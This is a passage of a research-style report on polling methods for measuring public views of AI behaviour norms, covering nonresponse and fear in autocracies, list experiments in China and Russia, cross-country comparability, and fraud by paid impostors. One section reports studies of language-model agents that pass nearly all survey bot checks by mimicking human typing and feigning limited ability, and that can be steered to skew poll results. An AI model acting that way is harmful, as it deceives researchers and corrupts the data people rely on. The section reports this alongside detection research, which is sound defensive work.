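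It is unclear whether people in autocracies refuse surveys for political reasons. Calvo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to refuse if they had a low opinion of the survey's sponsor. If that holds in autocracies, government critics will avoid state pollsters and loyalists will avoid independent ones. But the earlier studies were not about politically sensitive questions. Tannenberg expects people who suspect the government to give a safe answer instead of refusing, because a refusal would be too conspicuous.

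Both could be right, depending on the survey method. People can easily ignore a link to an online survey but find it harder to turn away someone at the door who might be an official, so a high response rate in an autocracy is not evidence that people feel free.

Direct evidence on this is hard to collect because a pollster usually learns nothing about the politics of people who refuse. Truex's estimate that about 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uneasy about revealing their attitudes to the regime comes from questions that participants left unanswered, not from refusals to take part. A better test would be to invite people whose opinions an earlier survey had recorded and see who declines, though this would still miss anyone who had refused the earlier survey.

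### Paid impostors and organised voting

Some people who answer surveys are not who they claim to be. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey-taking. Leib Litman, a psychologist at the survey company CloudResearch, found social networks where people share advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

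In a survey about national differences, respondents who lie about their country do more harm than those who answer carelessly. Someone in Nairobi who poses as an American to earn an American fee adds a Kenyan opinion to the American figures. Paying extra for respondents from a hard-to-reach country gives people elsewhere a reason to claim they live there.

Politically motivated groups may take part without being paid, and an open platform makes this easy. The voting system in Anthropic's 2023 experiment multiplies the agreement rates of different groups, so it would be especially vulnerable if anyone could join. Suppose a norm has a score of 0.56 from two groups, and an organisation then sends in 50 accounts that all vote against it. If the system treats these accounts as a third group, their estimated agreement is 1/52, or about 0.02, and the norm's score falls to about 0.01. A small, disciplined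 bloc could therefore use a rule designed to protect minorities to veto norms. Anthropic's experiment avoided this by recruiting participants through a survey company.

An openly shared survey link can attract fake answers even when the subject has no political value. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week, responses jumped to 2,334, and the research team suspected that AI had generated most of them.

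### Answers written by language models

Language models make fake answers harder to spot. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes surveys by itself. The program gives a language model an invented age, education, income and political party, and reminds it of its previous answers so that it stays consistent. It also imitates the way a person fills in a survey, pausing to read, moving the mouse naturally and making typing errors.

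The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of the standard questions researchers use to catch inattentive people and simple bots. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined nearly all the tasks that would have shown ability beyond a human's, such as quoting the American constitution exactly.

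Westwood then showed how someone could use such a program to distort a poll. When asked to name America's main military rival, the program chose China 86 per cent of the time. This fell to 12 per cent after he added one instruction never to give answers negative towards China. He also examined seven national polls from before the 2024 American presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each poll. Surveys of particular countries can be much smaller. In a national sample of 86, ten fake opponents would reduce 60 per cent support to 53 per cent.

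Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed what such a program can do, not how often people use one. Completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a commercial panel, building a credible history and remaining undetected for months while the company checks devices and behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking his results. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One author of the reply works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

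Prolific also paid for a study of how often AI agents answer online surveys, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the team flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders could not test its detection tool.

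*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to find out how often humans fail them, then kept the five that worked best. These checked for signs such as unnatural typing or obedience to instructions in invisible text. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans who looked up or pasted answers, so the failure rate is not the same as the share of bots.

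Fake answers are a particular problem for surveys about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete a survey. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. Without that step, they would have concluded that people on the platform were much more accepting of this use of AI than they were.

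Cost currently gives surveys some protection against automated answers. An expert who knew all the tests built a program for Zhang and colleagues that they never caught, but completing each survey cost $6.23 and paid only $1. Cheaper programs are easier to catch. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of models and software in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Three ran on the team's own computer for little more than the price of electricity. All nine failed at least one check, but the team had not tuned them to avoid detection, so a determined user might do better.

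Financial arguments also apply only to people who want to make money. Fifty responses at $6.23 each cost about $310, which is trivial for a government or political party that wants to change a published figure. Either would still need accounts on the panel and a good idea of what the tests are.

Real participants may also get help from a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. If someone pastes in a chatbot's opinion on how chatbots should behave, the developer collects the output of its own industry's products instead of that person's opinion. But a participant may also use a model to translate her own opinion into English. Rejecting her answer makes the language gap worse.

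### Why checking identity can be dangerous

Westwood thinks surveys that pick addresses or telephone numbers at random are probably immune to his program, and that panels anyone can join are most at risk. But random selection depends on records and access that weak states often lack. Platforms that let people sign up have to verify them instead. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses bank-style identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and software that looks for non-human behaviour.

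These measures also create a record of who took part. To prove that she is real and lives where she claims, a respondent may have to supply a passport, a photograph of her face, a phone number registered in her name and her location. This is a minor nuisance in Denmark, but in a country that punishes criticism, a leak, a court order or a dishonest employee could connect her name to her opinion of the government. People with risky opinions have the most reason to refuse these checks, so the checks can remove real critics along with fake respondents.

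Checking respondents' answers instead of their identities is not always safer for them. Rilla and colleagues found that written answers distinguished humans from programs better than timing or rating scales did, and they advise researchers to keep and analyse these answers. But a paragraph in someone's own words can reveal her job, her region or her family's history with the police.

The danger in practice is hard to judge. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, which is somewhat reassuring, but governments sometimes hide what they do to critics. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that visible repression can fall while total repression rises, because a government that can hide its actions more easily has less reason to hold back. A lack of reports of punished respondents therefore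 doesn't show that identity checks are safe.

One partial solution is to have one organisation check identities and another collect the answers. The first gives each verified person a single-use code, and the second accepts the code without learning whose it is. This stops people from answering twice and keeps names separate from answers, as long as the two organisations do not share their records and no government can force both to hand them over. The first organisation still has a list of everyone who took part, and that list alone could be dangerous where the survey had no permit.

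## Do people say what they think when an answer could be dangerous?

People may hide an opinion from a pollster if they think it could get them into trouble, even where nobody has ever been in trouble over a survey answer. Researchers cannot easily detect this, because someone who hides an opinion well gives the same answer as someone who never held it. Political scientists have spent years trying to estimate how many people do this, and much of their work concerns support for the leaders of China and Russia.

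### Weighing honesty against the risk

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part. It distinguishes people's private preferences from the public ones they express to others. East Europeans who despised their governments kept quiet about it, which made the governments look invincible.

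In Kuran's account, hiding an opinion does psychological harm. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, which summarises his theory, describes this harm as a loss of personal autonomy and integrity. Speaking openly is dangerous, and a person joins the opposition once that danger is smaller than the harm of staying silent. Each new critic makes speaking a little safer for the next, so the opinions people express can look stable for years and then change within weeks. Survey results collected when people are afraid to speak can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes their mind.

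For a single survey question, a simplified version of the calculation is enough. A respondent tells the truth if

value of speaking truthfully > chance that someone traces the answer × penalty

Suppose a respondent gains 2 units from speaking truthfully and would lose 500 if she were interrogated. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the police will see her answer, her expected loss is 5, and she lies. If she thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent, her expected loss is 0.5, and she tells the truth. A pollster cannot influence the police but can make answers harder to trace.

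Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, identify four beliefs that together can lead a respondent to hide her opinion. She has somebody in mind who might care about her answer, and she thinks that this person could learn or guess it, that they prefer a particular answer, and that she or others will suffer if she gives a different one. If any of these is missing, she may well answer candidly. The person could be an official, but could also be the interviewer, her employer or a husband in the next room, so people hide opinions in democracies too. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran listed Brexit, the election of Donald Trump, and the Russian and Iranian revolutions among the surprises that hidden preferences can cause.

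### How a list experiment works

A list experiment makes it harder to work out what a particular respondent thinks. The researcher randomly divides the sample into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents in both groups report only how many statements they agree with.

Suppose that people in the control group agree with 1.60 statements on average and people in the treatment group with 2.25. Chance alone decided who saw which list, so the extra statement should account for the difference:

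share who hold the view = 2.25 − 1.60 = 0.65, or 65 per cent

The researcher learns what share of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, but not which respondents do. A woman who answers "two" could have agreed with any two statements on her list.

The disadvantage is a large loss of precision. If each group has 1,000 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is

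1.96 × √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points

If the researcher had asked all 2,000 people directly and 94 per cent had agreed, the margin of error would have been about 1 point. The list is less precise because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and people's opinions on the harmless ones add variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000.

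A direct question can be biased and still come closer to the truth than a list experiment, whose unbiased estimate is noisier. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment gives the better estimate only if the direct question is wrong by more than 3.9 points, according to an *Errata* note on the work of Blair and colleagues. With 1,000 respondents, the threshold is 5.6 points. Blair and colleagues examined 264 list experiments and found that 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Showing that people conceal their views takes even larger samples. With 1,000 respondents, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 points.

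Researchers can recover some precision by giving everyone two lists with different harmless statements. Each person sees the sensitive statement on one of the two lists, which cuts the variance by about half.

A list experiment also relies on people counting honestly, and on the extra statement not changing how they count the others. The protection fails when someone agrees with all of the statements or none of them. If the sensitive statement is "I support the president", a person who answers "none" has revealed that she does not. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all or none of them. In face-to-face interviews, some people count on their fingers as the interviewer reads, which can give their answers away. Statements that officials could check, such as "I go to a sports match every week", also weaken the protection.

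### China

Political scientists at the University of Southern California ran list experiments in China, surveying about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 or so that November, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. In the list experiments, estimated support was between 65 and 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was between 85 and 89 per cent when people were asked directly, but just over 50 per cent in the list experiments.

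The team's article gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in its introduction but 25.5 in its conclusion. USC Dornsife, the college that publicised the study, says "up to 28.5". The results for individual questions are a safer guide than these summaries.

The team also asked people who would not join a protest against the government to explain why. Asked directly, only 8 per cent said they feared the consequences, and the rest said they supported the government's policies. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting.

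The researchers treat their estimates of support as upper limits because some people may worry about online surveillance even when they report only a number. As evidence, they point out that support was lowest for the statement about the system of government, which implicated the leadership least directly. But Chinese people may like Xi more than they like the system.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018 for *Making the List*. When asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, but the list experiment put trust at 76.7 per cent, a gap of 13.7 points. For local government the gap was only 5.3 points. The gap may be smaller because people fear local government less, but the list estimate for local government was so imprecise that Nicholson and Huang could not rule out trust below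 50 per cent.

Their largest gap concerned a decision China's government had just made, in March 2018, to remove the limit on how many terms a president can serve. Among people who gave an opinion when asked directly, 59.6 per cent supported the change. The list estimate was 22.6 points lower, or about 37 per cent. Among people who had directly answered "neither support nor oppose", the list estimate of support was only 44.2 per cent, so a neutral option on a sensitive question may attract people who are against the government's position.

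Estimates of overstated trust in China's national leadership range from about 4 to 28 points. Nicholson and Huang attribute the lowest estimate to Wenfang Tang, who included a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in 2012 and 2013. The University of Southern California team thinks Tang's list protected respondents poorly, partly because officials could have verified some of the harmless statements. Nicholson and Huang also cite two online studies with estimates of 25 and 28 points. The 25-point estimate comes from Robinson and Tannenberg, whose *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* describes four list experiments, all of which showed bias. The surveys differ in year, sample and wording, so nobody can say how much of the range reflects a real increase in fear.

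Concealment also varies between groups within China, which can distort comparisons between them. When the University of Southern California team asked directly, members of the Han majority seemed less supportive of Xi than ethnic minorities were. In the list experiment, the Han were more supportive by about 20 points, so relying on the direct answers would have put the two groups in the wrong order. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government and people with low incomes did not. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, likewise found the most self-censorship among respondents who were wealthy, urban, female or young. One explanation is that people who have done well under the system have more to lose.

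Fear may not be the only reason for these gaps. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored higher on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, so some of the exaggeration may be closer to good manners than to fear. Self-monitoring made no significant difference on the presidential term limit, where Nicholson and Huang think fear dominated.

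### Russia

The Russian experiments suggest that a gap between direct and indirect answers does not always mean people are hiding their views. Early in 2015, Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were very high, and some observers suspected that people were lying to pollsters. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, concluded that they mostly were not. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 put his support at 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when people answered directly. Each survey had about 1,600 respondents, so a difference of 5 points was well within the margin of error.

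The same team repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, when Russian security services poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and the authorities later arrested him. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that list estimates of Putin's support were now 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that many people who said they supported him were pretending.

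To check this, they ran placebo experiments, in which the extra name on the list was one that nobody should be afraid to discuss. They used Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader; Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982; and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had stood for president as the Communist candidate. Russians have little reason to lie about whether they admire Castro, so the direct and list figures should have matched, but they differed.

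| Person | Survey, 2021 | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) | −23 and −19 |
| Putin | June | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) | −23 and −21 |
| Castro | March | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Brezhnev | June | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Grudinin | June | 30% | 18% | −12 |
| Navalny | March | 22% | 23% | +1 |

Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, meaning that people tend to undercount more as the list gets longer. They do not fully understand what causes it. It was smaller in 2015, when support for Castro was 9 points lower by list than by direct question. Between the two periods, interviewers switched from paper to tablets and the polling company took over the random assignment, but neither change obviously explains the difference.

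Support for the placebo figures, Castro and Brezhnev, was 36 to 40 per cent lower in the list estimates than in direct answers, and support for Putin was 30 to 37 per cent lower. If people undercounted Putin as they undercounted Castro and Brezhnev, little or none of the gap in his support is evidence of lying. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, extended the work to mid-2022 and found gaps of 10 to 20 points. They still thought the evidence was, on balance, consistent with Putin being roughly as popular as the polls suggested.

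People expressed about as much support for Navalny directly as by list, but that doesn't show they answered the direct question honestly. Supporting him openly just after his arrest was plausibly the riskiest answer in the whole series. If people undercounted him on the list, as they did the three placebos, his real support was higher than either figure, and the two matched because undercounting lowered one about as much as concealment lowered the other. If they undercounted him at the same proportional rate as the placebos, his real support was about 37 per cent instead of 22. Three placebos are weak evidence for a constant rate, though, and Frye and colleagues suggest that the size of the error may vary from one politician to the next.

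*Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) measured support for the invasion of Ukraine among Russians while it was under way. In an online sample of 3,000, 71 per cent supported the war when asked directly and 61 per cent did in a list experiment, a majority by either method. The gap was especially large among people who got their news mainly from television. However, if the list experiment undercounted support by as much as the 2021 placebos did, that could account for the whole 10-point gap.

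### How much of the gap is fear?

Blair and colleagues combined 21 list experiments on support for authoritarian governments and found that direct questions overstated support by 14 points on average. Conditions vary so much between studies that this average poorly predicts the gap in any one country. According to the *Errata* note, the middle half of the true gaps probably lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points. In 13 other experiments, people understated their criticism of such governments by 8 points on average.

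Artificial deflation may explain part of the difference between the two averages. When people pretend to support a government, the list figure should be lower than the direct one, and undercounting makes it lower still. When people hide criticism, the list figure should be higher, and undercounting conceals some of the increase. Correcting for a general undercount of only 3 points would reduce the first average from 14 to 11 and raise the second from 8 to 11. The studies covered different places and questions, so this doesn't prove that undercounting contributed to the difference. But the 14 points are not a measure of fear alone, and Blair and colleagues warn that they are comparing two methods without knowing the true figures.

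The question about protest is therefore the best evidence that people in China conceal their views. Undercounting pushes list estimates down, yet the share of people who admitted to being afraid rose steeply on the list. But Frye and colleagues mention a related project in which online respondents overstated their support for Putin on lists. If the same happened in China, where the survey was also online, the lists would overestimate how many people are afraid and underestimate how many feign support for Xi.

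### People who say "don't know"

A cheaper approach is to look for signs of concealment in surveys that already exist. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, counted how often people said "don't know" or gave no answer in the World Values Survey, which has covered almost 100 countries. Some people decline because they have no opinion, so Shen and Truex subtracted the rate for harmless questions from the rate for sensitive ones:

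self-censorship index = share not answering questions about the regime − share not answering harmless questions

The questions about the regime covered confidence in the government, democracy and human rights. The harmless ones covered trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. If 9 per cent skip the first set and 4 per cent skip the second, the index is 0.05.

On average, the index was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. China had some of the highest scores, but people in Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe showed little sign of avoiding political questions. Shen and Truex infer that these questions may not be very sensitive in many authoritarian countries, and doubt that many people there fake support for governments they secretly hate.

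This inference can fail because a frightened person may not dare to stay silent. Tannenberg expects this of people who suspect that an official is asking. If everyone knows which answer the government wants, "don't know" looks like mild criticism. As repression increases, critics may first go silent and then pretend to be supportive, so the index would rise and then fall again.

A simulation published in 2024 shows how badly the index could mislead. It gave 2,000 imaginary countries identical opinions and varied only the penalty for dissent. A highly repressive country ended up with the same score as a democracy, although 42 per cent of its people were critical of the government and none of them said so. This happened because the simulation assumed that the government also punishes silence, though less severely than criticism. Real survey results from Uzbekistan look similar. Fewer than 2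 per cent of respondents declined to say how much confidence they had in the government, and fewer than 3 per cent expressed a lack of confidence. In Pakistan in 2001, by contrast, many people did not answer, but more than half said they had little or no confidence. The rate of "don't know" answers is therefore not a reliable sign of whether people dare to criticise the government.

The people who stay silent may also differ from those who give false answers. In China, Shen and Truex found the most nonresponse among women, older and less educated people, those with rural household registrations and those outside the Communist Party. In their list experiments, Nicholson and Huang found the most exaggeration among the better off. Perhaps marginalised people avoid the question while comfortable ones give the approved answer, but some people who say "don't know" may really not know.

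### Looking for patterns in the answers

Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, propose looking at a person's whole set of answers. They divide respondents under authoritarian rule into true supporters, candid critics and people who falsify their preferences. Researchers can then look for these groups in the data with latent profile analysis, which treats the sample as a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. It estimates the size of each group and how likely each respondent is to belong to it.

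Suppose respondents rate the government, the courts, local schools and the price of food from 1 to 10. A true supporter might give 9, 8, 7 and 7, and a candid critic might give 2, 3, 3 and 2. Someone who gives the government 10 and everything else 2 fits neither pattern. If enough people answer this way, the analysis can identify them as a third group, and the researcher can consider whether they are hiding something.

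This approach lets researchers avoid relying only on their own judgement about which questions are sensitive. Baik and Shen applied it to simulated data, the World Values Survey and the Chinese General Social Survey. The technique identifies groups of people with similar answers, but it can't show why they gave them. The person who rates the government 10 might sincerely admire national leaders and blame local officials for the schools. Nicholson and Huang's lists suggest that many Chinese people do trust the central government more than the local one. Baik and Shen therefore describe the method's results as evidence that preference falsification may exist.

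### Which questions about AI are dangerous?

These experiments were all about leaders, governments, protest or war, and none covered how an AI assistant should behave. It is therefore an assumption that people hide their views on AI behaviour norms for similar reasons, and it is more plausible for some norms than for others. The four beliefs that Blair and colleagues describe give a rough way to sort the norms, here for a country whose government punishes criticism.

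| Should an AI assistant... | Who might object to an honest answer? | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| use a cheerful or a formal tone? | Hardly anyone | Very low |
| admit when it is unsure? | Hardly anyone | Very low |
| discuss contraception with unmarried adults? | Relatives, neighbours or religious authorities | Low to high, depending on local law and who can hear |
| describe opposition policies as fully as the ruling party's? | Officials, or an employer with ties to them | Moderate to high |
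| give a critical account of the government's record? | Officials | High |
| explain how to reach blocked websites? | Police | High, because "yes" may suggest that the respondent does this |
| report users to the authorities? | Officials if she says no, neighbours if she says yes | High |

This ranking is a judgement, and people who know the country might change it. A good way to check it would be to ask respondents or focus groups what they think others want to hear, as Blair and colleagues suggest.

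The last question in the table is difficult because people may lie in both directions. Someone who opposes reporting may say yes to please the state, while someone who supports it may say no to avoid looking like an informer. Suppose 60 per cent of the public favour reporting, a tenth of the public hide their opposition and another tenth hide their support. The survey would still record 60 per cent. A list experiment would also give 60 per cent, so comparing the two results would show no average gap, even though one person in five gave a false answer in the survey. A researcher could discover this only by comparing groups who fear different people, which takes a very large sample.

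Many AI questions have no official answer. A respondent who has never heard a minister discuss chatbots may not know what the government wants her to say, so she has no safe answer to copy. This makes "don't know" a more useful sign that someone is hiding an opinion than it is for questions about the president. The sign is still ambiguous, because many people have not thought about how an assistant should behave. Its meaning could also change suddenly if the government announced a policy.

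How an organiser collects answers also affects the danger. Someone who ranks a critical reply first, as in OpenAI's study, can say she liked its style, but she may lose that excuse if she has to give written reasons. An AI interviewer like Anthropic's removes the human whom people might want to impress, but someone who worries about online surveillance may not trust a promise to remove names. Blair and colleagues note that in surveys generally, letting people fill in their own answers protects them from the interviewer and anyone listening, but the state may still be able to connect the answers to them later.

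### A list experiment for an AI norm

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people in such a country think an assistant should give critical accounts of the government. It could ask one group how many of these things an assistant should do: make jokes, remember earlier conversations, and reply in the user's dialect. A second group would get the same question with "give critical accounts of the government" added to the list.

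Agreeing with this norm is closer to criticising a government, for which Blair and colleagues found an average gap of 8 points. The 14-point figure doesn't fit here because it describes people who exaggerate their support. Undercounting could hide an 8-point gap completely, as it may have done with Navalny, so a list experiment that finds no difference would be weak evidence that people answered the direct question honestly.

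One solution is to ask about the opposite norm too. Suppose 40 per cent say directly that the assistant should criticise the government on request, and the list gives 43 per cent. When other respondents consider whether it should decline to do so, 60 per cent say yes directly and 43 per cent by list. Concealment and undercounting work against each other in the first pair and together in the second, so

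concealment − undercounting = 43 − 40 = 3 points

concealment + undercounting = 60 − 43 = 17 points

Concealment is then 10 points, undercounting is 7 points, and true support for the critical norm is 50 per cent. This calculation works only if the two norms are exact opposites and people undercount both equally. Placebo statements about harmless features of an assistant would help check the second condition.

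The main obstacle is the sample size required. With the typical variation that Blair and colleagues report, a list experiment on the 86 or so people per country in Global Dialogues would have a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point gap, a developer would need roughly 4,400 respondents in a single country, or about 2,300 if each person answered two lists. Either number is more than OpenAI's study had across all its countries.

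## Are differences between countries real, or produced by the questions?

Surveys in two countries can produce different results even when everyone answers honestly, because people may understand the question or use the answer scale differently. This matters to a developer deciding whether an AI assistant should have different defaults in different countries. If British and Chinese users want different things, a single default may suit only one group, but if the questions created the difference, the developer would be adapting its product to a flaw in the survey.

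### What surveys across countries have found

One of the more detailed comparisons is about how AI should be regulated, not how an assistant should behave. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

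The features were combined at random, so a researcher can measure how much each one mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it. The table gives these differences in percentage points. A minus sign means people chose proposals with the feature less often than proposals without it.

| Country | Regime type in V-Dem's data | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
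|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Liberal democracy | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | Liberal democracy | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | Liberal democracy | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

People in all seven countries wanted AI regulated and leaned towards safety, though in India and China the leaning was too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in these two countries want technology to bring economic growth. But India and China are also the only autocracies in the study, so their political systems or respondents' caution about what they tell a pollster could explain the result equally well. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations.

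Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied something closer to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. They ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to find out how much users valued 11 ethical principles in medical, financial and educational AI. Overall, people gave the highest priority to privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and low priority to sustainability and solidarity. Priorities differed between countries, but the samples averaged only about 207 people per country. The largest group of respondents, 47 per cent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

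Surveys of general attitudes show large differences too. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, uses a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. In 2025, 59 per cent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and 52 per cent agreed that AI products make them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. The Chinese result may be hard for outsiders to check, because Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China directly and may not have published them.

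The same chapter shows how much the wording of a choice can matter. When Ipsos and Google asked people about their priorities for AI, 58 per cent chose "advancing science, medicine and other fields" and 41 per cent chose "protecting industries through regulation". Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, however, preferred safety to innovation. Someone who wants both new medicines and protection from dangerous AI could choose science in the first survey and safety in the second, because protecting industries is a different aim from protecting people. Whether a poll found that the public prefers innovation or safety would depend mostly on which alternative the pollster offered.

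An earlier study linked people's moral choices to their country's institutions. In the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, players decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. They generally preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over those who crossed illegally. This preference was weaker in countries with weaker rule of law, perhaps because people there are used to seeing others break rules without punishment.

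Critics have pointed out that the players were volunteers, many of them young men, and that the game made them choose between lives. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that many people would rather have a car that treats everyone equally, and say so when given that option. The same question can also mean different things in different places. Crossing on red is an avoidable risk in a city with working traffic lights, but there may be no better way to cross where the lights are often broken or drivers ignore them. Two players with the same respect for the law could therefore judge a pedestrian who crosses on red differently.

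### What it takes to compare two averages

Researchers usually study an attitude that they cannot observe directly by asking several questions about it. Suppose they want to measure how cautious people think an AI assistant should be. They ask whether it should warn users about risks, refuse when it is unsure, and check before it acts, each on a scale from 1 to 7. A common model of the answer to each question is

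answer = intercept + loading × attitude + random error

A question's loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. Its intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for this at three levels, each stricter than the last.

1. **Same structure (configural invariance).** The three answers have to go together in both countries. This fails if people in one country see refusals as censorship, so that those who want more warnings do not also want more refusals.
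2. **Same loadings (metric invariance).** One extra unit of caution has to raise each answer by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can then compare relationships, for example whether older people are more cautious than younger people to the same degree in each country.
3. **Same intercepts (scalar invariance).** People who are equally cautious have to give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

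Comparing national averages requires the third level. If the loadings are equal, the gap between two countries on a question is

gap in averages = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in attitudes

Suppose people in both countries have an average caution of 4 and the loading is 0.5. If the intercept is 3 in one country and 3.8 in the other, the average answers are 5.0 and 5.8. This gap of 0.8 comes entirely from the intercepts, and it is about as large as the widest gap Lundgren and Tallberg found in support for AI regulation, between China (5.59) and India (4.77).

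To test for invariance, a researcher first fits a model in which each country has its own loadings and intercepts, then makes the loadings equal across countries, and then the intercepts too. If the model fits the answers much worse after one of these steps, the countries differ in the loadings or intercepts which that step made equal. The test requires several questions about the same attitude. Lundgren and Tallberg measured general support for regulation with one question, and Stanford HAI's figures are also for single statements, so this test can't check whether those answers are comparable across countries.

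Surveys of many countries often fail at the third level, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that national averages can be informative even when the test fails, if they predict other facts about countries as theory expects. That is a reasonable check, but it can mislead if people's answering habits also vary with wealth or political institutions. An average that partly reflects those habits would predict a country's wealth quite well and still misrepresent its attitudes.

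### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Others prefer the ends of a scale, and still others avoid them. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and they can produce a gap between countries if a style is more common in one country than in another.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how they use the scale rather than greater enthusiasm, so they rely mainly on the choices.

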